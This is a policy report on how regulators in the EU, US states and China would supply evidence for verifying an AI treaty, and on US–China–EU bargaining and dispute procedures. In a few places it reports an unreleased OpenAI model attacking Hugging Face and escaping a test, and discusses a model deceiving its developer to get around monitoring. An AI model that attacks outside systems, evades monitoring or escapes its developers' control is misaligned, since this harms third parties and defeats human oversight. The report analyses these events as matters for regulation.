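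The AI Office also depends on companies' own ideas of safety. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose these as decisions, and their definitions are hard to compare. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these decisions. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside laboratories, which would let officials see more of how companies make them.

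Lawmakers have already amended the AI Act. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems other than general-purpose models, so a foreign verifier might have to deal with several European regulators.

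### What Washington can only request

No federal law requires a developer to have a frontier model tested before releasing it. An order from the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Federal agencies still have general powers. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions about their business. But none of these powers gives an agency regular information about new models.

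The current US federal system relies on developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with every major American frontier laboratory to test models before release. It has completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes give CAISI a version of a model with weaker safeguards so it can look for dangerous abilities that the safeguards would hide. A foreign government would want the same access, and CAISI's work suggests that the technical part of such a test is feasible when the developer cooperates.

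The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed in June 2026, added a second voluntary system. Under the order, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a set level becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government early access to it for up to 30 days. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the order disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for models.

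CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised the details in August but did not publish them. Other governments therefore cannot see which abilities the test measures or what score makes a model "covered". There are good reasons to keep cyberattack tests secret, but other governments can learn little from the results without knowing the questions.

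### What California, New York and Illinois require

American states have gone further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main law, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It counts only incidents in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes control.

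These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. This requirement matters for verification because it covers models that the public may never see.

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or gets hurt. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the damage was enormous, or if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

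New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, as explained in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Large developers will also have to tell a new state office who owns them. That office can write further reporting rules, so New York could respond more quickly if the original rules prove inadequate.

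Neither state sends inspectors to check what a company reports. Illinois will come closest, because from 2028 large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and explain every departure from the law. The company will publish the audit report with sensitive parts removed and send it to the state. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a sympathetic one, but a foreign government would still learn more from an audit report than from a company's description of itself.

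The federal government may yet override these state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to suspend state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models and make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care. The Senate version could produce better evidence for a treaty than the state laws it replaced, because one national regulator would have power over a model's release.

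### China: approval before the public can use a service

Chinese rules focus on services that could influence public opinion. Since 2022, companies that run such services have had to register their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. They report what the algorithm does and how they assessed its safety. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended the registration requirement to public chatbots and other generative AI, which also need a security assessment. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the national filing process.

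A national standard, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks that the assessment should cover, including political content that the state forbids, discrimination and violations of privacy. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. This threshold may be reasonable for offensive text, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a biological weapon, because a single useful answer could be enough.

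Regulators can also inspect a service after launch. The 2023 rules require a company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and to give inspectors technical help. If a company refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend the service. Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require companies to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

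China sets shorter deadlines than California for reporting incidents, but its rules are for cybersecurity. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a relatively serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. The rules might cover an AI agent that broke into another company's systems, but probably not a model that deceived its developers without damaging a network.

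China has begun to address dangerous capabilities too. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is guidance rather than law. China's ethics rules, which apply to research before release, require outside experts to review some high-risk projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger health or safety.

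Chinese officials can learn far more than these rules oblige companies to report. They can summon executives at short notice, the Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and state bodies hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of firms such as ByteDance and Alibaba. If Beijing signed an agreement, these informal powers might help it enforce its terms quickly. They would be much less useful to a foreign verifier because they leave few records to check.

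### Side by side

The table leaves out New York and Illinois, whose rules resemble California's.

| | European Union | US federal government | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a duty** | Putting a general-purpose model on the market; stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing; companies volunteer | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion |
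| **What companies report** | Technical documents, training compute, risk assessments, serious incidents | Whatever they agree to share | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, critical safety incidents | Algorithms, data sources, security assessments, cybersecurity incidents |
| **Who may inspect** | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Government testers, if the company agrees | No routine inspectors | The internet regulator and other ministries |
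| **Penalties** | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | None for declining to take part | Up to $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service; fines under cybersecurity and data laws |
| **Main exemptions** | Military and national-security uses; research before release | Not applicable | Lawful activity of the federal government | Models that the public cannot use |
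| **Sharing with foreign governments** | Possible under a confidentiality agreement | Government decides; classified results need special authorisation | Foreign governments are not among the listed recipients | Needs official approval |

New York's law is worded more loosely than California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the state office send incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion and does not limit these to American ones. No one has tested whether New York could send a report to the EU, and the federal government would probably object if the state tried to send one to China.

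### A model that nobody outside sees

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 100,000 H100s about two weeks. The company never releases the model and uses it only to speed up its own AI research. A project like this could start an intelligence explosion, so a treaty's inspectors would very much want to know about it.

The EU's AI Office might not learn about a model that a company has not released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Huxiu considers this gap serious because the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The act's preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The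 AI Office could cite the statement on systemic risk to question a company about an internal model, and the company could cite the exemption to refuse to answer, but the office would first have to know that the model existed. Huxiu suggests that the law may develop a new category of "quasi-provider", with duties that begin during training.

California would learn nothing either, because the model is below its threshold. If reinforcement learning later raised the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the law would apply, and a company with enough revenue would have to send the state a summary of any assessment it had made of catastrophic risks from using the model internally. California's law is clearer than the EU's on this point. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and a well-funded laboratory with no product might not have enough revenue for the duty to apply.

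CAISI would see the model only if the company volunteered it. In China, the rules on generative AI would not apply, because the public could not use the model. Chinese officials might well hear about it through an ethics review or their contacts in the company, but they would have no obligation to tell anyone abroad.

If the company built the model for its country's armed forces instead, the civilian regulators would learn even less. The AI Office has no authority over exclusively military systems. California's law does not count the lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The Pentagon would know whatever its contract entitled it to know. The Chinese armed forces would know about their own model, which Beijing could classify as a state secret. In each case, the people who knew most would work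 for the government that a foreign verifier was trying to check.

### Three compliant companies, no common evidence

Suppose three companies, in France, California and China, each release a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each sells only in its own market and obeys every local law. A treaty limits training to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a foreign verifier wants to know whether the companies have stayed below the limit.

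The French company has recorded the compute in its technical documentation, so the AI Office can ask for the figure. The Office could share it with the foreign government only if that government had signed an agreement to keep such information confidential.

The Californian company has to work out whether it has passed 10²⁶ FLOP to know whether the law applies, but the law does not require it to publish the total. Its report would give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and summarize the risk assessment. A verifier could infer that the model had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not whether it had used less than 3 × 10²⁶.

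The Chinese company has filed a security assessment and a description of its training data. The application reportedly also includes a question about the computing resources used for training, but no duty depends on the number of operations used in training, and the regulator does not publish the answer.

Even if all three supplied a total, the totals might not be comparable. The Commission's guidelines count the compute a company uses to generate artificial training data. California's law lists the original training run and later modifications, but does not mention generating data. If a company used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate the data, its total under the Commission's guidelines would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. In California, it could argue that the total was only 8 × 10²⁵, which is below the state's threshold.

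The safety evidence would be even harder to compare. Companies in France and California can choose many of their own tests and decide what counts as a dangerous result. The Chinese test is more uniform, but it mostly concerns content. The French company's model might pass a test of whether it could help an amateur grow a virus, while the Chinese company's model passed a test of whether it gave politically acceptable answers. The verifier could not tell from these results how either model would have done on the other's test.

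A verifier would also have to consider whether the companies had told the truth. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation. If a lie had a 25% chance of being discovered, the expected fine would be $250,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, so the expected fine at the same chance of discovery would be €150 million. Lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation would add to the expected cost in both cases. None of these penalties would deter a company whose government had told it to lie.

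Domestic law does not fill that gap because it assumes that the regulator and the company have different interests. A treaty verifier has to allow for the two working together. It also has to look for undeclared training runs, while most domestic rules start from a company's own account of its models. The US government might trust an EU certificate for a French company, but it would not trust a Chinese certificate about a secret Chinese government project.

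Governments could make their regulators' records more useful to each other without giving foreigners immediate access. They could agree on one way to count FLOP and one form for reporting incidents. They could also require companies to give a foreign body a cryptographic commitment to each document they file at home. If a dispute arose, the foreign body could ask for the original and check it against the commitment.

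By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model or company meets them.

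## Why do Washington, Brussels and Beijing want different agreements?

The three governments want different agreements, so shared forms and definitions would be of limited help. The United States wants to stay ahead in AI, China wants access to the technology and an equal say in the rules, and the European Union wants other countries to accept legal limits like its own.

### The United States: stay ahead

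In its July 2025 AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration told officials to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. The UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

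The Trump administration seems to object less to verification than to letting others run it. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The administration's strategy is compatible with American-led checks on other countries' laboratories, but not with UN inspectors in American data centres.

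Washington has a lead in AI to protect, though it may be small. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports official estimates that Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones, while industry leaders increasingly describe the two countries as about even. The American lead in computing power is much larger.

Trump's tone on AI regulation changed more than his policy did during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation as a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president. In October he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management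 but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so Beijing has to consider whether anything Trump signed would last beyond his presidency.

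The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China and argue that the United States must protect its lead, but they also call for cooperation with China on safety, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that would require Chinese cooperation, and also for keeping the restrictions on chip sales to China.

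### China: sovereignty, development and the UN

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and that foreign suppliers must respect national sovereignty. It opposed exclusive groups and barriers that keep other countries from the technology, and it supported creating an international AI institution within the UN framework.

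In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Its stated aims were practical cooperation, common standards and help for developing countries, and did not include inspections.

These principles suit China's interests. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and many developing countries want cheap AI more than limits on superintelligence. China offers them models they can download and adapt. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) contrasts this open-source approach with Washington's market-driven one. A rule that guaranteed access to advanced chips would also help China, which currently has trouble buying them.

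A state can accept inspections and keep its sovereignty. China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepts its inspectors, under rules that formally apply to every member. It would probably find a similar AI inspectorate easier to accept than one designed by the United States, though neither country has offered to open its military data centres.

Disagreement inside China is harder for outsiders to see, but official and semi-official sources differ in emphasis. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" a dialogue on AI. Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but the state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" because it combined a slowdown with measures to hold China back.

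### The European Union: rights, and a weak hand in models

The EU focuses first on the rights of people affected by AI. Its AI Act bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and the EU wants other countries to adopt similar protections. The main treaty of this kind is the Framework Convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, then under President Biden, signed it, but China took no part in negotiating it.

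The convention requires governments to keep uses of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They report on their own compliance to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It could help someone challenge an unfair automated decision, but it would not help a verifier find a secret training run.

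Europe has few frontier developers, the best known being France's Mistral, so strict rules for the most advanced models cost its companies less than they cost American ones. Its influence comes from its large market and from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Not all European businesses welcome the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years.

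The EU also cannot commit its members to everything that a verification treaty might require. National security remains each member state's own responsibility, so the EU could not agree on France's behalf to inspections of a French military data centre. The Dutch government, rather than the European Commission, decides whether ASML may export a particular machine.

### Would a US–China bargain bind the EU or bypass it?

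A treaty between Washington and Beijing could not legally bind the EU, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it.

In practice, the two governments could impose much of it by controlling access to chips. European data centres depend on American designs, and Washington can require licences for their export. For example, a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have let ten EU countries buy American AI chips largely without limit and capped sales to the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also relies on access to chips to persuade other countries to join.

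The EU would have some leverage, because the treaty's verifiers would want ASML's sales records and would have to satisfy European privacy law before replaying Europeans' conversations. But Washington might negotiate with individual governments instead of the EU. In 2023 it negotiated limits on sales of chip-making tools to China directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

If the United States and China reach an agreement, they are therefore likely to write it without the EU and enforce it in ways that constrain the EU. The EU may accept this for a ban on very large training runs, which few European companies could afford. It would be less willing to accept an agreement that decided which safety tests a model must pass, since EU law already covers that.

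### What the summits of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The table lists the results relevant to AI.

| Meeting | What they announced | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A relationship of "strategic stability" and new channels for talks | Whether the talks take place |
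| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Whether the channel works, but not whether it carries every serious incident |
| Washington, September | A plan to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications | Whether they sign it and answer each other's calls |
| Shenzhen, November | An understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Nothing, without access to military records and systems |

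Even though Washington and Beijing used the same phrase in May, they described their agreement differently. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that technology specialists were unsure what the new channels would achieve.

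Larger meetings followed in the summer, but they produced no bilateral limits. Xi attended the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where China promoted its approach to governance. The UN had planned to hold the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month. The General Assembly had created the dialogue alongside the scientific panel in 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. They can help governments agree on facts, but neither can carry out inspections. The summer's summits showed the United States and China moving further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

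Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI alongside trade in New York on 20 September. Five days later the White House published the results of the Washington summit, and the Chinese State Council then published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

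| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text does not use the term. The difference matters little in a dialogue, because everyone knows what the talks are about, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty. A ban on "superintelligence" could apply to hypothetical machines far more capable than people or, in the White House's usage, to chatbots.

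Neither text defines an incident. If the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face happened again, Washington might regard it as a domestic matter because the model is American and Hugging Face is based in New York, while Beijing might want to know that a frontier model had escaped from a test. On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

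A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore makes a reasonable case for regular contact. Routine test calls would at least show whether each side could reach the right officials quickly.

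According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had expected the November talks to cover good practice in testing models before release. The leaders met on 19 November, and Bessent described their understanding on military AI as a major achievement of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports nothing from him about an exchange of testing methods. It is less clear whether the AI dialogue held its own session.

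The military understanding is ambiguous. Bessent first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview he said only that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version could cover a drone choosing its target, which the second might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

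Biden and Xi made an earlier statement of this kind in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Its wording was narrower and clearer, but it also included no way to check compliance.

Analysts still see some value in these steps. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Before the Washington summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argued that the leaders did not need a formal agreement yet, and could create political room for one by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

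Washington has also been organising suppliers without China. Its Pax Silica declaration, launched in December 2025, commits a group of partners to cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign at the time. The declaration does not provide for inspectors, but customs and company records could show whether members changed what they bought and sold. In September 2026, CNA's *US-China AI race* described Southeast Asia as a growing focus of US and Chinese efforts to build AI partnerships. Groups like Pax Silica could eventually help a verifier trace chips, but to Beijing they look like the exclusive groupings that its 2023 initiative opposes.

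### Chips, copying and closed markets

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Washington sees such controls as protecting its security while it negotiates. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to slow China down whether or not the two countries reach an agreement.

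The controls also make it harder to trade chips for inspection. Bessent said the H200 was still the best NVIDIA chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to develop their own. If China no longer wants the chips on offer, Washington cannot get much in return for them.

The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, adds to the mistrust. In September the US government accused six Chinese companies of maliciously copying American models this way, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's embassy called a similar accusation in April "baseless", and Beijing says that Washington wants to build a monopoly. Distillation is common and is not illegal in itself, although American developers' terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

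The copying can be cheap and hard to spot. Suppose a company wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, so the answers would cost $20,000. Spread over 1,000 accounts, that is $20 each, which looks like ordinary use. An American official who believes Beijing tolerates this copying will suspect that a Chinese inspector would collect outputs for the same purpose.

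The United States and China also keep each other's products out of sensitive systems. The United States has ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, citing supply-chain and data-security risks. In 2023 China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron. Governments that don't trust a rival's chatbot on office computers are unlikely to trust its monitoring devices in their data centres.

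Business ties have survived all the same. Microsoft and Amazon offer Chinese models to their cloud customers, and Qualcomm and Huawei announced a patent agreement in October. These companies cooperate because each side profits and can sue if the other breaks the contract. But a government that broke an AI treaty might gain a military advantage that no court could take away.

### Who would gain from a pause?

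Washington and Beijing also each fear that a pause would favour the other, and either could be right, depending on the terms. In 2025, the United States had about five times as much computing power as China across the largest known clusters.

- **A ban on new AI chips** would preserve that ratio. China would object, because its own factories might otherwise narrow the gap.
- **An equal ceiling on each country's total computing power**, set at China's current level, would bring the ratio to one to one. Only the United States would have to switch anything off.
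- **A limit on the size of each training run**, as in Scher and colleagues' treaty, would stop both countries from using their largest clusters to train frontier models. The United States could still run about five times as many copies of existing models.

Each of these rules would favor one country over the other, and both countries would consider their position in chips important. Beijing could object to Amodei's proposal because, if both countries slowed down while American chip restrictions stayed in place, the United States could keep adding chips for permitted work faster than China could.

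A negotiator might offset one rule with another, for example by letting China buy more chips if it allows inspectors to check where they go. The United States and China would still have to estimate what the concession was worth, and each has a reason to overstate how much it is giving up.

### Is the disagreement about values or about power?

The argument over chips is mostly about power. If China had the best chips and the United States had trouble buying them, Washington would probably be the one complaining about export controls. China does not reject such controls on principle, since it restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need, in response to US tariffs.

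The governments would still disagree about speech despite the reversal. Chinese safety assessments cover political content that the state forbids, and neither Washington nor Brussels would accept a global test that marked a model down for criticising a government. The governments would also still disagree about whether police may use AI to follow people through a city, because that dispute concerns what the state may do to its own citizens.

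Close allies with shared values can also disagree. During negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty about rights and democracy, American officials under Biden pressed for more freedom to decide how its rules would apply to private companies. The EU wanted the rules to cover companies more fully.

Negotiators can often leave disputes about values out of an agreement. A treaty on training compute need not mention political speech, and inspectors can check how many FLOPs were used to train a model without judging its answers. But negotiators cannot leave out the competition for power, because the treaty would limit the technology that each side thinks makes it powerful.

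### Can they agree on one shared danger?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, despite their deep disagreements. An engineered virus would endanger Americans and Chinese alike, whatever their views on free speech, and a superintelligence outside anyone's control would threaten the Communist Party's rule as well as American democracy. Beijing may have an extra reason to fear such a system because it values control so highly. Xi says that AI must remain under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

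One objection is that the two leaders may not share a belief in the danger. For an agreement to work, both would have to believe in the danger strongly enough to give something up. According to the same article, Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

A rule against a narrow danger can also have broad and unequal effects. For example, a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would have little effect on American frontier companies, which mostly keep their weights secret already. It would hurt Chinese companies much more, because they win users abroad by offering downloadable models. A ban on using AI to automate AI research would hurt American companies more if they were closer to doing it. Beijing might see the first rule as an attack on its industry, and Washington might see the second as a way for China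 to catch up.

And a narrow promise can still fail for want of checking. The Soviet Union accepted the Biological Weapons Convention's ban while running Biopreparat.

On balance, differences in values do not seem to prevent a narrow agreement between Washington and Beijing. The history of arms control shows fairly clearly that governments with different values can reach one, and these two have already agreed in principle that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But that agreement did not require either side to give up any capability or allow inspections, so it is weak evidence that they would accept a rule requiring both. A joint list of the incidents that each side must report, with a few details that the other could confirm independently, would be a small step that provides better evidence. It would reveal far less than a data centre inspection, and drafting it would require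 the two governments to agree on which dangers worry them.

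## What happens when a violation is suspected?

Suppose Chinese inspectors pick a record at random from a declared data centre in Virginia, repeat the computation and get a different answer from the one on file. The operator may have hidden forbidden work, or a machine may have made a mistake. Cankaya leaves the investigation out of his design because it is partly a political question. The table shows one possible procedure for this case, which combines parts of his design with Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

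| Step | Who decides | How long it may take | How the accused could delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The verifier's staff decide whether to pursue it | Seconds to a day | Blame the equipment |
| Request for more records | The verifier asks and the operator answers | Hours, if the agreement sets a deadline | Say that the records are damaged or classified |
| Inspection | The treaty's council, or the accusing country alone | About 8½ days | Vote against it, or argue over which rooms inspectors may enter |
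| Finding | The parties, a joint commission or an agency | Weeks to years | Offer one innocent explanation after another |
| Response | Each government, or the council | Minutes to switch off chips, months for sanctions | Promise to stop, bargain or use a veto |

The 8½-day figure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It requires at least 12 hours' notice, then allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, and 84 hours for the inspection. Inspectors already stationed at the data centre could start sooner, but they might need permission to go beyond their usual checks.

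In Scher and colleagues' treaty, the Executive Council approves these special inspections by consensus. The United States would sit on the council, so it could block an inspection of its own data centre. Either country's inspectors can refuse to approve a large training run, so the voting rules favour caution before the run starts. After an alarm, the need for consensus favours the accused country. The treaty requires operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, but either government could veto the shutdown too.

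Reaching a finding could be the slowest step. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after Iran's secret nuclear work was exposed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 missile treaty banned. Russia denied it, the treaty's joint commission never settled the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

### Why most alarms would be false

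Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, each site raises one false alarm a year, and two real violations that year also set off alarms. The inspectors would get 1,002 alarms, only two of them real. A government that made an accusation after a single alarm would almost certainly be wrong. One false alarm per site a year is optimistic, since Kimpson's monitor raised one in less than nine hours of permitted work on a single GPU.

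More tests would help. A second, independent test that confirmed 90% of real violations and dismissed 99% of false alarms would leave about 1.8 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 15% of the remaining alarms would be real. A third test of the same quality would raise that to 94%. But the two extra tests would together dismiss about one real violation in five. They might also share a weakness, such as a bad reference recording, in which case the third test would add little.

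Inspectors might want to stop the suspect chips while they investigate. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per GPU, idling 10,000 GPUs for a week costs about $3.4 million. Idling them after every alarm would cost $3.4 billion a year across the 1,000 sites. Waiting for the second test would reduce the cost to about $40 million a year, but would give a real violator more time.

### Telling a fault from an evasion

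A failed check does not reveal its own cause. Cankaya distinguishes three results:

- The operator cannot produce the record, or the record does not match its code. This counts as failing the check outright, so "we lost the file" is no defence.
- The record matches its code, but replaying the computation gives a different output. The operator may have described the computation wrongly, the equipment may be faulty, or the chips may have been doing something else.
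- The two sides' checking computers disagree with each other. No result leaves the room, and the disagreement itself needs investigating.

In the Virginia case, a replay gave a different output. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, until the problem can be attributed to error or malice. He does not specify the steps. Inspectors might begin by replaying the record on different hardware. If the output then matched, the first machine was probably at fault. If it still didn't match, they could ask for every record from the same chips that day. A random fault should affect only a few of those records, whereas a large training run would need many forbidden computations.

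An innocent operator has good reasons to refuse the later steps, because they expose more of its secrets. Refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt unless the parties have agreed in advance that it counts as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs. If the inspectors cannot decide, they can keep the case open, since the operator has to store the records and inspectors with better software might later find something in them.

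### Who would judge?

The simplest arrangement is to let the countries judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would have them consult each other and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. At the other extreme, a government could let inspectors from a country with little stake in the competition over AI development decide.

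| Judge | How vetoes could bias it | How staffing could bias it |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | Neither side has to accept the other's verdict | Each side's experts work for its own government |
| A joint commission | The accused can block a finding | Members may divide by nationality |
| An international agency | Its council may protect powerful members | Governments choose its head and pay its budget; experts may come from the companies they inspect |
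| Inspectors from third countries | Either rival may refuse particular inspectors | Inspectors may favour an ally or lack experience of frontier AI |

The weaknesses of an agency would be unusually severe in the technical body that Scher and colleagues' treaty would create. The United States and China would appoint its director-general for four years, could recall that person early and would fund the regular budget. A director-general who found against either country would risk being recalled or losing funding.

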